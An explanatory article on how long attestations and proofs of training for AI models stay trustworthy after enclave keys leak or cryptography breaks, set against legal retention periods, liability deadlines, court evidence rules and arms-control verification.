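# How long evidence about AI training stays trustworthy after enclave keys leak or cryptography is broken

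## What counts as evidence about a training run, and how can it fail later?

A program trains an AI model by working through data in small batches and adjusting the model's weights, often billions of numbers, after each batch. Someone with the finished weights can learn little for certain about which data was used or how much computing the run took, but laws, licences and international agreements may depend on those facts. Developers therefore need records that outsiders can check, usually without seeing the data or the weights, which developers treat as trade secrets.

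*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such records can cover: dataset identifiers and sampling rules, training scripts, the software environment, settings such as batch size and random seeds, the type of chip, and the run's start and end times. A developer can sign such a list with its own key, but the signature shows only that the developer vouches for it.

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a processor region that isolates a program from the machine's owner. Its hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran in a genuine enclave. A proof of training is a mathematical proof that a particular model resulted from a stated procedure on particular data, and a checker can verify it without seeing the model or the data. Someone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip maker and the chip's resistance to attack, while someone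 who relies on a proof has to trust that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). Either kind of trust can stop being justified years after the evidence was filed.

### A run in 2027, a dispute in 2037

Suppose that in 2027 a developer trains a large model and claims that the training data excluded a certain publisher's archive and that the run took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the limit in an agreement that binds the developer. The developer obtains an attestation and a proof of training and puts both in its compliance archive. Such proofs are still far too expensive for large models, so this example assumes that costs fall. Nobody outside the company receives a copy or records the date. In 2037 the publisher sues, the body that supervises the compute limit also questions the developer, and the developer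 presents the two files.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, describes an "attester" that produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" that appraises it, and a "relying party" that decides what to do. In one of its examples, a bank's server refuses to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state, so the server needs an answer at the time of the transaction. In the 2037 dispute, the relying party is a court, the verifier is an expert witness, and the evidence is ten years old.

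### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Both files use a few basic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a digest. The same data always give the same digest, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find two different inputs that share one. A digest of a few dozen bytes can therefore stand in for terabytes of text.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check is a calculation on the message, the signature and the public key, so it succeeds for any signature made with the secret key, no matter who made it or when.

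A commitment is a short value that fixes some data without revealing them. A developer can publish a commitment to its dataset, keep the dataset private, and later prove things about the committed data. The developer cannot swap in other data afterwards.

### Inside the attestation

Intel's TDX, a widely used enclave technology, protects a whole virtual machine. The specification for Intel's attestation software (Intel, 2023) describes a setup phase before any attestation. A small enclave on the machine, written by Intel, generates the attestation key, the secret key that signs all attestations from that platform. A second Intel enclave checks that the first is running on the same machine, then certifies the attestation key with its own key, which is unique to the processor and its patch level. Intel issues a certificate for this second key, and the certificate chain ends at Intel's root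 authority.

To get an attestation for the training program, the virtual machine requests a report from the hardware. The report contains a measurement (a 48-byte digest of the virtual machine's initial contents) and four more registers of the same size, to which software can add measurements during the run. It also has 64 bytes that the program can fill with any data. Intel suggests a random challenge, a public key or the hash of a larger block of data. The developer in the 2027 case would use a hash. Its program would write a run record containing the digest of every data file, a count of operations and the digest of the final weights, then put the hash of that record into the 64 bytes. The run record must also be kept on file, because its contents can't be recovered from the hash. The first Intel enclave then signs the report with the attestation key.

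Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* guide lists the checks open to a verifier. For the court's expert they come to this:

- Does the signature lead, certificate by certificate, to Intel's root? If so, a genuine Intel processor made the attestation (as long as all the keys stayed secret).
- Was the platform patched to an acceptable level?
- Is the measurement the digest of the training program that the developer says it used?
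- Do the 64 bytes match the hash of the run record on file?

None of the signed fields holds a date. The program can write "2027" into its run record, but a forger with the attestation key can write the same date into a forged record.

The third check can also miss problems during the run. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that such evidence is static. It identifies the program, but an attacker may still swap the model's weights after the measurement or divert the program while it runs. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most available enclaves sit on ordinary processors, where full-scale training is often impractical. Its design keeps the model state and the checking logic in the enclave, sends the heavy arithmetic to an untrusted graphics processor, and recomputes random samples of the results. The attestation then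 covers the checking program, while confidence in the arithmetic comes from the sampling. Nvidia's newer graphics processors have their own enclave features, which Allen and colleagues consider practical for AI work, so the 2027 developer may not need this design.

### Inside the proof of training

A zero-knowledge proof involves a public statement and a secret "witness" that makes the statement true. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives a concrete list of the public parts for a proof about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They are a hash of the starting weights θ₀, a description of the training program Π, a commitment c to the dataset, the final weights θ_T or their hash, and the proof itself. The description of Π covers the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the rule for random seeds and the budgets for batches and passes over the data. In symbols, the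 statement is that there exists a dataset D such that

c is a commitment to D, and Π(θ₀, D) = θ_T.

The dataset is the witness, and the developer keeps it. To cover the publisher's archive, the 2027 developer has to add a condition, for instance that no file in D has a digest on a list of digests of the archive's files. The compute claim is simpler. If the model's size is public, the expert can use ordinary arithmetic to calculate the maximum number of operations from the budgets in Π.

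To check the proof, the expert also needs a verification key, a public value that specifies what kind of statement the proof is about. In some proof systems, a procedure called a trusted setup generates this key from a secret that the participants must then destroy. Anyone who keeps a copy of that secret can construct proofs of false statements, and the checking software will accept them.

The guarantee that a false training claim will be rejected can weaken over time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of soundness, under which the verifier has only a negligible probability of accepting a false statement from any efficient malicious prover. "Efficient" limits the guarantee to attackers with realistic computing power and known methods. An attack that nobody could carry out in 2027 may be routine in 2037, and the verification software will accept its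 output just as it accepts an honest proof. *ZKBoost* (2026), which deals with a simpler family of models, requires more, namely that anyone who outputs a valid proof must "know" a dataset that yields the model. Zero knowledge protects the prover, since the proof reveals nothing about the witness except that one exists.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built a system that proves the training process, with a new commitment and proof after every iteration. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, by contrast, the developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks test sequences, and the developer proves the committed model's score on them. This is useful to an auditor who wants to know what a model can do, but it would not help the 2027 developer answer the publisher, because the proof doesn't cover the training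 data.

### Authentic evidence for a misleading claim

An authentic attestation or proof establishes only the statement it encodes. Allen and colleagues write that statement as Output = Program(Input) and illustrate its limits with a program that fetches a weather report. The evidence can show which website the report came from, but the report may still be wrong. The certificates in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) also refer to a committed dataset, and the paper explicitly does not cover attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges that dataset.

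The 2027 developer could exploit this without breaking any cryptography. It could start the run from weights that an earlier run had already trained on the publisher's archive. The proof would still be correct, because D does not contain the archive, and the earlier run's operations would not count towards the limit. The developer could also reword the articles. Moving one comma changes a digest completely, so a list of digests catches only exact copies. A more careful statement could prevent some of this, for example by requiring random starting weights from a public seed, but it has to be drafted in 2027. Evidence that was misleading when the developer made it stays misleading, even if the keys stay secret and the cryptography is never broken.

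### Three dates

A different kind of failure comes from a break, an event that lets people forge some kind of evidence. The break may be a leaked attestation key, an exposed setup secret or a solution to a supposedly hard problem. Its effect on a record depends on the order of three dates: when the record was made, when the break occurred and when the record is checked.

If an expert checks the evidence before a key leaks or the cryptography is broken, the finding remains good. For example, a regulator's expert might examine the files in 2029 and the attestation key might leak in 2031. If the break comes before the evidence is made, the record is suspect from the start, even if nobody knows about the break yet. The hard case is when the developer makes its evidence in 2027, the break comes in 2031, and the expert checks the record in 2037. The record passes every test, but the expert can't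 tell from those tests whether it dates from 2027 or was made after the break and backdated.

Maniatis and Baker worked through the same problem for ordinary signatures in *Enabling the Archival Storage of Signed Documents* (2002). In their example, an author signs a manifesto in July 2001 with a key certified by a certification authority. On 28 November a burglar steals the authority's master key, and the authority discovers and announces the theft the next day. From then on, readers can't tell whether the author's certificate is genuine, because the burglar could have issued backdated certificates. The author's opponents could also work out her own key after it expires in July 2002, then sign a contradictory manifesto that looks as old as the original.

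An attestation depends on a similar chain. A forger needs only one of the secret keys between the report and Intel's root, since each key higher up can certify a new key below it. The fictional authority discovered its burglary within a day, but the 2027 developer may not learn of a theft so quickly. A thief who plans to use a key has good reason to hide the theft, so a court will often know only a date by which the break had already happened.

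One way to measure how much a break weakens a record is to divide the probability of a valid record if the developer's claim is true by the probability if the claim is false. Before the break, the second probability is close to zero (leaving aside gaps in the statement itself), so the record is nearly decisive. If a developer making a false claim would have had an even chance of getting and using the leaked key after the break, the ratio is at most two. The record is still some evidence, but a court would not want to decide a large case on it.

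### Forging and disowning

A break most obviously helps a guilty developer. Suppose the developer trained on the archive in 2027 and filed nothing because an honest training program would not have attested otherwise. After the leak in 2031, it writes a run record that omits the archive, hashes it, adds the measurement of a legitimate training program and signs the result with the leaked key. With a setup secret, it can also forge the proof by committing to a clean dataset it never used and "proving" that this dataset produced its model. If the court expects both files, the developer needs both breaks or a plausible explanation for the missing file.

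A break can also help a developer disown a genuine record. Suppose the developer filed a truthful run record in 2027 that lists the archive, and in 2037 a former employee gives the record to the publisher. The developer replies that the attestation key has been public since 2031, so anyone could have made the document. The same argument can hurt an honest developer whose genuine record shows that it left the archive out, because the publisher can dismiss that record as a possible forgery.

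Email shows why it matters whether a signature can still convince outsiders. Mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM, which is meant to stop spam and spoofing. According to *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2019), after emails from the US Democratic National Committee leaked in 2016, third parties used the signatures of Google's mail server to confirm that messages were real, in some cases against the denials of party officials. *KeyForge* treats this as a flaw in email and proposes that mail servers publish their signing keys after a delay long enough for every message to arrive. Anybody can then forge old messages, so a stolen mailbox proves nothing to outsiders. That may well be a good idea for private mail, but if a court needs a record ten years later, the signature would no longer show that the record is genuine.

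Specter and colleagues also distinguish signatures that only the recipient can forge from signatures that anyone can forge, and the same distinction applies to enclaves. If the developer extracts the attestation key from its own machine and tells nobody, only the developer can forge records. Records in its favour are then worthless as evidence, but a record that incriminates it remains credible because nobody else could have made it. Once the key is public, anyone could have forged the incriminating record, so it stops being credible too. A developer with such a record against it therefore has a motive to post the key anonymously and blame a break-in.

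## How long must the evidence stay trustworthy?

The 2027 developer needs its two files to convince people for as long as someone can still dispute them. Three intervals add up to that time. Let g be the gap between the end of training and the release of the model, p the period in which the law allows a claim or an inspection, and d the length of the proceedings that follow. The evidence then needs a life of

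L = g + p + d.

Most legal periods start when a product reaches the market, but the attestation and the proof date from the training run, so the time between the two, g, must be added to the legal period. Suppose the run ends on 1 April 2027 and the developer releases the model in Europe and the United States on 1 October 2027. Then g is half a year. It can be much longer if the developer later launches a new product based on the same model. If that happens in 2031, the evidence about the model is more than four years old before the new product's legal period starts.

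No statute fixes d. The Authors Guild sued Google over its scanning of library books in 2005, and that case ended in 2016. Oracle sued Google over copied Java code in 2010, and the US Supreme Court issued the final ruling in 2021. Most lawsuits end far sooner, often in a settlement, but ten years seems a sensible allowance for a well-funded dispute over a valuable model. Even an examination made before any break may not settle the matter, because a retrial can involve a new expert. Oracle's case went before one jury in 2012 and another in 2016.

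### Duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act sets the longest fixed record-keeping periods. The provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities until ten years after the system reached the market (*Article 18*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the provision). Under Annex IV, that documentation includes descriptions of the training data and the computing resources.

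The European Union amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment kept the ten-year requirement but delayed when it takes effect. Article 18 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. A stand-alone high-risk system released on 1 October 2027 would therefore precede the start date by two months. Under the transitional rule in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the duties apply to such a system only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

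For general-purpose models, the ten years come from a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model's release. The law firm Freshfields lists the training process, training data and computing resources among the contents of that documentation, so it covers both of the 2027 developer's claims. For developers outside the EU, Article 54 of the Act also requires their European representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. For the 2027 model, both periods end on 1 October 2037.

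A developer can meet these duties with evidence that no longer convinces anyone, because the rules require it to keep documents, and a file whose signing key leaked in 2031 still counts as a document in 2037. If a provider goes bankrupt, Article 18 leaves it to each member state to decide how the documentation stays available. In 2026 the European Union added a stronger tool by letting the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI, order the operators it supervises to retain all data and documents it considers necessary for checking compliance. The provision sets no maximum period.

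American state laws require less. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer may redact trade secrets from the safety documents it publishes but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The current form of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same rule. The original New York State Senate bill also required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. The replacement text dropped this requirement, and the governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

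Illinois applies the longer retention formula only to the audit report. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. A developer that withdraws its model in 2033 can discard the report in 2038. None of the three states requires anyone to keep the training data, intermediate copies of the weights or a signed run record.

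All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The 2027 developer claims it stayed below that number. If the claim is true, these laws don't require the developer to keep any evidence about the model, including evidence that the claim is true.

The definition also adds the computing used in later fine-tuning to that of the original run. Suppose the 2027 run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and the developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on further training in 2030. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model now falls under the laws. If the second run takes only 0.5 × 10²⁵, the model stays outside them, but the developer can show this only with a trustworthy count from 2027, and will need that count again after each later round of training.

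### Claims for injury and damage

A person harmed by an AI product can sue long after a five-year retention period has ended. In Europe, the main law is the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. The publisher in the 2027 case can't use it because it doesn't cover copyright losses.

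Suppose instead that the 2027 model is a medical assistant and a patient blames it for kidney damage. The patient argues that the developer trained it on drug studies that journals had already retracted. The developer answers with its proof of training, which includes a condition excluding those studies.

The patient has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Whatever the patient knew, the right to compensation ends ten years after release, on 1 October 2037, unless they have already started proceedings. If the patient could not sue in time because the injury was latent, the limit is 25 years, which moves the date to 1 October 2052. Mondaq's *Product Liability Directive* advises manufacturers to take the 25 years into account when deciding how long to keep documents.

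A "substantial modification" also restarts the ten- or 25-year period, which then runs from the release of the modified product. The directive leaves the definition mainly to product-safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A large retraining of the medical assistant in 2031 could qualify, and latent-injury claims about the retrained version would then be possible until 2056.

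A recent vaccine case shows how slowly such disputes can move. The claimant received the vaccine on 20 March 2003 and reported symptoms from 2004, and the Court of Justice of the European Union gave its judgment on 26 March 2026, according to Dilworth (2026), in *EU Judgment on Limitation and Long-stop provisions of the PLD*. Even after 23 years, the judgment only answered questions of law. The case fell under the old directive, which had no 25-year rule. An adviser to the court had proposed relaxing the ten-year limit for progressive illnesses, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Liability for Vaccines* (2025) explains, but the court declined. Linklaters' *CJEU clarifies time limits under the EU Product Liability Directive* notes that the court also reminded claimants that they can interrupt the ten years by starting proceedings, even if they request only a declaration. A patient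 can therefore file early to preserve the claim, and a court may not examine the training records until much later.

The ten-year limit also applies only to claims under the directive, not to national claims on other grounds, such as negligence. German law allows up to thirty years from the harmful act for claims over bodily injury. If a court treated the release as that act, a negligence claim against the 2027 developer could be brought until 2057.

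American law differs by state. A statute of limitations typically gives an injured person two or three years, often counted from the discovery of the injury. Some states add a statute of repose, which cuts off claims a fixed time after the sale even if nobody has been hurt yet. Texas sets fifteen years for product claims. Illinois sets ten years from the sale to the first user, or twelve from the first sale by any seller if that ends sooner, for strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. California and New York have no general repose period for products. In California the limitation period also pauses while the injured person is a minor, so someone hurt in 2035 at the age of one could sue until 2054. (Courts disagree about when an AI model counts as a product, so some of these claims may have to take the form of negligence.)

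### The publisher's copyright claim

US copyright law gives the publisher three years to sue after its claim "accrued". The copying took place during training, so on the strictest reading the claim expires in the spring of 2030. Most federal appeals courts instead apply a discovery rule, which starts the three years when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable care. A publisher can hardly discover what went into an unreleased model, so in practice the three-year period starts at release or later. If a former employee of the developer reveals the dataset in October 2036 and the publisher had no earlier reason for suspicion, the publisher can sue until October 2039.

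The statute has no outer limit that would prevent this. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages even for old infringements. The Court assumed without deciding that the discovery rule was valid, so a later judgment could still shorten the period. In 2037, the developer would probably argue that the publisher should have noticed much earlier, for instance when users first got the model to reproduce articles. If the developer wins that argument, whether its attestation can still be trusted no longer matters in that lawsuit.

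The following table lists the dates, and its last column adds ten years of proceedings. The evidence's age on that later date is measured from 1 April 2027.

| Purpose | Starting event | Years | Last date for the 2027 model | After ten years of proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU documentation of general-purpose models | Release | 10 | October 2037 | – |
| EU documentation of high-risk systems | Release of the system | 10 | Applies only after a significant design change (public-sector systems: from August 2030) | – |
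| California and New York: unredacted documents, models above 10²⁶ operations | Not stated, presumably publication | 5 | October 2032 | – |
| Illinois: audit report, models above 10²⁶ operations | End of deployment | 5 | 2038, if withdrawn in 2033 | – |
| EU product liability | Release | 10 | October 2037 | October 2047 |
| EU product liability, latent injury | Release | 25 | October 2052 | October 2062 |
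| German negligence claim, bodily injury | Harmful act | 30 | October 2057 | October 2067 |
| Texas product liability | Sale | 15 | October 2042, for a sale on release day | October 2052 |
| US copyright | Discovery of the infringement | 3 | October 2039, if discovered in October 2036 | October 2049 |
| Compute agreement between states | First declaration | Life of the agreement | None | – |

A developer that plans only for its European documentation duty needs evidence that stays trustworthy for about ten and a half years. For a medical product, the evidence must stay trustworthy for over 35 years.

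### How a court authenticates an old file

American federal courts set a low bar for admitting a record. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering the record to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims it is. The party can do this by describing the process that produced the record and showing that the process gives accurate results. For the attestation, an expert would explain the enclave, the measurement and the certificate chain.

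Since 2017, two further rules have often made live testimony about authenticity unnecessary. Rule 902(13) accepts a qualified person's written certification that an electronic process generated a record accurately. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data, which are usually checked by comparing hashes. If the hash of the copy in court equals the hash of the file on the developer's server, the copy is exact. This doesn't solve the problem of 2037, because the hashes would also match if the file on the server had been forged in 2032.

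Rule 901 has a special provision for documents and data that are at least twenty years old. The 2027 files would be old enough in 2047. They must also be in a condition that creates no suspicion about their authenticity, and come from a place where they would likely be if genuine. A leaked attestation key is a good reason for suspicion, so the developer would have to rely more on where the files were kept, for example in an archive with an outside custodian and access logs from 2027.

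A leak doesn't automatically keep the attestation out of court. In *United States v. Safavian* (2006), a federal judge in Washington admitted many emails over the objection that someone could have altered them. The judge reasoned that the mere possibility of alteration isn't enough to exclude emails as a matter of course, since paper documents can be altered too. The opponent can still argue to the jury that the attestation deserves little weight, so the dispute after a break is mostly about how much it proves.

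European law offers stronger support for timestamps, which are evidence from someone other than the claimant that data existed by a certain date. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, certain supervised companies can issue "qualified" timestamps, and courts presume that the date on such a timestamp is accurate and that the data have not changed since. If the developer had bought one for its two files in 2027, the publisher would have to show in 2037 that the date was wrong. The regulation also provides for qualified preservation services, which must be able to keep a qualified signature trustworthy after its technology is no longer sound. A 2024 amendment added qualified archiving services. The law presumes the integrity and origin of data stored with such a service for as long as the service preserves them.

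An attestation doesn't get these benefits by itself, because Intel's signature on a report is not a qualified signature or seal. A European court may admit the report, but the presumptions don't apply to it. American courts don't have to apply the European presumptions, although a timestamp from an independent company would still be useful evidence under Rule 901.

### Who bears the burden after a break

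In the copyright case, the publisher has to prove that the developer more likely than not copied its archive, so the developer doesn't have to prove its innocence. Whether the developer needs the attestation depends on what other evidence the court has seen.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model reproduces long passages from the archive, and the judge puts the odds that the developer trained on it at 4 to 1. An unbroken attestation might be a thousand times more likely to exist if the developer's claim is true than if it is false. That would change the odds to 4 to 1,000, and the developer would win. If the key has leaked and the attestation is only twice as likely to exist if the claim is true, the odds become 4 to 2 and the publisher wins. If the publisher's evidence were weaker and the odds started at 1 to 3, the developer would win without any attestation. A break therefore does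 the most harm when an honest developer has suspicious facts to explain.

The patient's case is harder for the developer because several provisions of the EU directive shift the burden onto the developer. A claimant who shows that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can protect trade secrets during disclosure, so a developer can't refuse simply because the dataset is confidential. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, and a proof of training would need a good deal of explanation.

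A second presumption applies if the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The developer may rebut the presumption. A forgeable proof harms the developer most here, because the developer now bears the burden and was relying on the proof to meet it. The developer also bears the burden of proving the directive's defences. A developer that argues nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, for instance, has to prove it, partly with records of what it knew and did in 2027.

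Deleting old records is risky too. American courts can punish a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a foreseeable lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the harshest sanctions, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, apply only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A developer that deletes its dataset under a routine five-year schedule probably escapes those sanctions, but it loses the only thing that could have replaced a broken proof.

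### Agreements between states

The body that supervises the compute limit in the 2027 case may have no deadline. Arms-control treaties give an idea of the time spans. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had an initial term of ten years from 2011 and, after one extension, ran until February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. An agreement on AI training would probably start with declarations of existing models and past runs, because a party could otherwise hide a powerful model by claiming that it predates the agreement. Weights don't decay, so a false initial declaration could still matter after thirty years.

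Nuclear inspectors already face this problem. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a state that wants to disarm completely has to account for all the plutonium it ever made. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published an account for 1944 to 1994 that listed 111.4 tonnes of plutonium produced or acquired. Of that, 2.8 tonnes were an "inventory difference", the gap between the recorded and measured amounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the gap equals about 350 bombs. It need not mean theft, since early measurements were poor and some material stayed in pipes and waste, but after fifty years nobody could tell from the records alone where all of it went.

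North Korea's case involved possible deception as well. In 1992 the country declared it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency's inspectors analysed samples from the site, and the products of radioactive decay pointed to several operations between 1989 and 1991. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States more than 18,000 pages of operating records going back to 1986. The recipients had to ask when the pages were written, much as the court's expert does in 2037.

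The inspectors could check the paper records against physical evidence. Steve Fetter set out the general approach in *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993). Neutrons in a reactor change trace impurities in its graphite at a known rate, so inspectors can take samples from an old reactor and estimate how much plutonium it made over its life. AI training leaves nothing comparable in the chips. Electricity bills, purchase records and satellite images can show that a data centre was busy in 2027, but not which data it processed. An AI agreement would have to rely much more on records, and on the cryptography that protects them.

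In Yonadav Shavit's proposal *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), each AI chip would regularly store a hash of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data and intermediate weights. Inspectors would collect the hashes from a sample of chips and ask for transcripts that explain them. They would need both records. If the developer deletes the transcript after five years, inspectors can no longer learn anything about the run from a stored hash, so an agreement built on this method would have to require developers to keep transcripts for as long as inspectors may ask questions.

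Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten addressed the long wait between declaration and disclosure in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). A state may refuse to list all its weapons sites at the start of negotiations, because the other side could use the list to target them if the talks failed. In their scheme, the state writes the complete declaration at the start but gives the other side only a cryptographic commitment to it. The state reveals entries in stages as the political process advances, and inspectors check each one against the commitment and on the ground. The paper applies this to a possible denuclearisation of North Korea.

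For AI, a state could commit to a list of all its large training runs and open the entries over the years. The commitment has to stay binding until the state opens the last entry. If the state learns after fifteen years how to open it in two different ways, it can replace an embarrassing run with a harmless one. The scheme's advantage over the 2027 developer's archive is that the other side has held the commitment since the first day, so the state can't backdate it even if every signing key later leaks.

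States also have to worry about forgery by their rivals, who have far more resources than a company in a lawsuit. Suppose an agreement accepts attestations that lead to Intel's root. A Chinese inspector would have to trust that no American agency can extract a key from a chip in a laboratory or make Intel certify a false one. Otherwise the United States could forge perfect records to hide its own secret runs. China would also worry that American officials could fabricate a record of a forbidden run on Intel machines in China and show it to other governments. The United States would have the same doubts about Chinese chips. If outsiders can't tell a genuine record from a fabricated one, an innocent state can't clear itself, and a guilty state can dismiss true evidence as forged, as a company can after a key leak.

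Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, described this situation for nuclear test monitoring in *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988). A sensor in one state, the host, sends data to another state, the monitor. The host must not be able to forge readings that show no explosion. But if the monitor holds the only secret key, it can forge readings that show one, and third countries have no reason to believe its accusation. Simmons proposed that each party add its own authentication to the same data, so that each needs to trust only the part it contributed. Forging a record then requires every party's key. A state can't discredit the archive by publishing its own key, because the others' authentication remains valid.

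An AI agreement could copy this by having a device from each side sign the run record in the data centre. This protects against a stolen key or a dishonest government, but if all the devices use the same kind of signature, one mathematical advance would break them all. Each state would therefore want its own copy of the signed records in the year of the run, before anyone has had decades to work on breaking the cryptography.

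## What happens to past enclave attestations when an attestation key leaks?

A leaked key puts more or fewer old attestations in doubt depending on its place in the chain between the chip and the vendor's root. Intel, AMD and Nvidia arrange that chain differently.

### Intel's keys

Every Intel processor that supports enclaves has a root secret in its fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that the factory sets permanently. Intel generates these secrets at random in an offline facility, as Morphisms' *Key Derivation* describes. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, Intel also keeps copies because it needs them to support attestation later.

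The processor derives its certification key from the root secret and its security version, a set of numbers that rise as the owner installs security patches. A patched machine therefore has a new certification key and needs a new certificate. In the 2027 developer's machine, the certification key certifies the attestation key, which signs the attestations. TDX uses the same chain of keys as SGX, Intel's older technology, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

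A specification by Intel (2020) describes the higher levels of the certificate chain. One intermediate authority certifies servers with a single processor, another certifies servers with several, and Intel's root certifies both authorities. A certification key's certificate lasts about seven years, an intermediate authority's certificate lasts about fifteen, and the root certificate lasts until the end of 2049.

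Servers with several processors have platform root keys, which their owner registers with Intel. Intel stores these keys and uses them to derive the public halves of later certification keys. Anyone who stole the root keys could presumably derive the private halves too. Under another option, Intel discards the root keys as soon as it has derived a certification key, and sets the certificate's "CachedKeys" flag to false. An expert who finds that flag set to false in 2037 can rule out a theft of that server's root keys from Intel's store.

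### AMD's and Nvidia's keys

SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting virtual machines, uses an attestation key that is unique to one chip and one firmware version. AMD certifies this key directly. A key for each processor family and AMD's root key sit above it in the certificate chain (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*).

The way the chip derives its attestation key matters for old records. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the procedure, which starts from a root seed in the chip's fuses. In simplified form, if H is a hash function and s(v) is the seed for firmware version v, then

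s(255) = root seed, and s(v − 1) = H(s(v)).

The seed for version 10, s(10), is the root seed hashed 245 times. Someone who has s(10) can calculate s(9), s(8) and so on, but can't run the hash backwards to get s(11). The chip hashes s(v) further to make the attestation key, so a thief who copies only that key can sign only for version v. Asad and colleagues are referring to this case when they write that the key for one version doesn't reveal any other.

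AMD chose this direction to protect newer firmware. Attackers who break into an old version can't sign as a patched machine. Old records need the opposite protection. A thief who obtains the seed for the 2031 firmware can calculate the attestation key for the 2027 firmware and sign a record that names the correct old version. (Some signature schemes evolve their keys the other way, so that today's key can't sign for last year.)

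Cloud companies that don't want to reveal which chip a customer is using can sign attestations with a different AMD key. AMD keeps the seeds for these keys, and their certificates don't identify a chip. If one of these keys leaked, an expert couldn't use its certificate to limit the doubt to one server.

Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors work similarly. Each chip gets a private identity key during manufacture, and a chain of certificates links the attestation key to that identity and ends at Nvidia's root certificate.

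The table shows how far each kind of leak reaches. The last column gives the earliest date a forger could plausibly put on a record.

| Leaked secret | Machines in doubt | Earliest plausible date |
|---|---|---|
| Intel attestation key | One | Start of the certificate for that security version |
| Intel certification key | One, but the forger can create new attestation keys for it | Start of the same certificate |
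| AMD attestation key | One | Release of that firmware version |
| AMD seed for one firmware version | One | The chip's first use |
| Root secret in the chip's fuses | One | The chip's first use |
| Vendor's stored copies of root secrets | Every chip in the stolen part of the store | Each chip's first use |
| Key of an intermediate authority | Every machine it certifies, and machines that never existed | Start of the authority's certificate |
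| Vendor's root key | Every machine under that root | Start of the root certificate |

A leak from a single chip leaves records from all other chips intact, but if a developer made its whole record on that chip, all of it is in doubt.

### No date to check

Neither a TDX report nor the AMD report that Asad and colleagues describe contains a date. To check that a report is new, the verifier sends a random number, and the program must immediately return a report that includes it. A court in 2037 can't rely on this check, because a forger can invent a random number and claim that an auditor sent it in 2027.

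Amazon's Nitro enclaves include a timestamp in the signed attestation document. This is useful while the key stays secret, but a forger who has the key can put any timestamp in a document.

Other fields can set an earliest possible date, but nothing in the file sets a latest one. A report that names firmware from 2029 can't come from 2027, and a certificate's start date also rules out earlier records.

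The signature doesn't show when it was made either. Intel and AMD use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme that mixes a random number into each signature. For the same content, an honest signature from 2027 and a forged one from 2031 have the same probability distribution, so no test of the signature can tell them apart.

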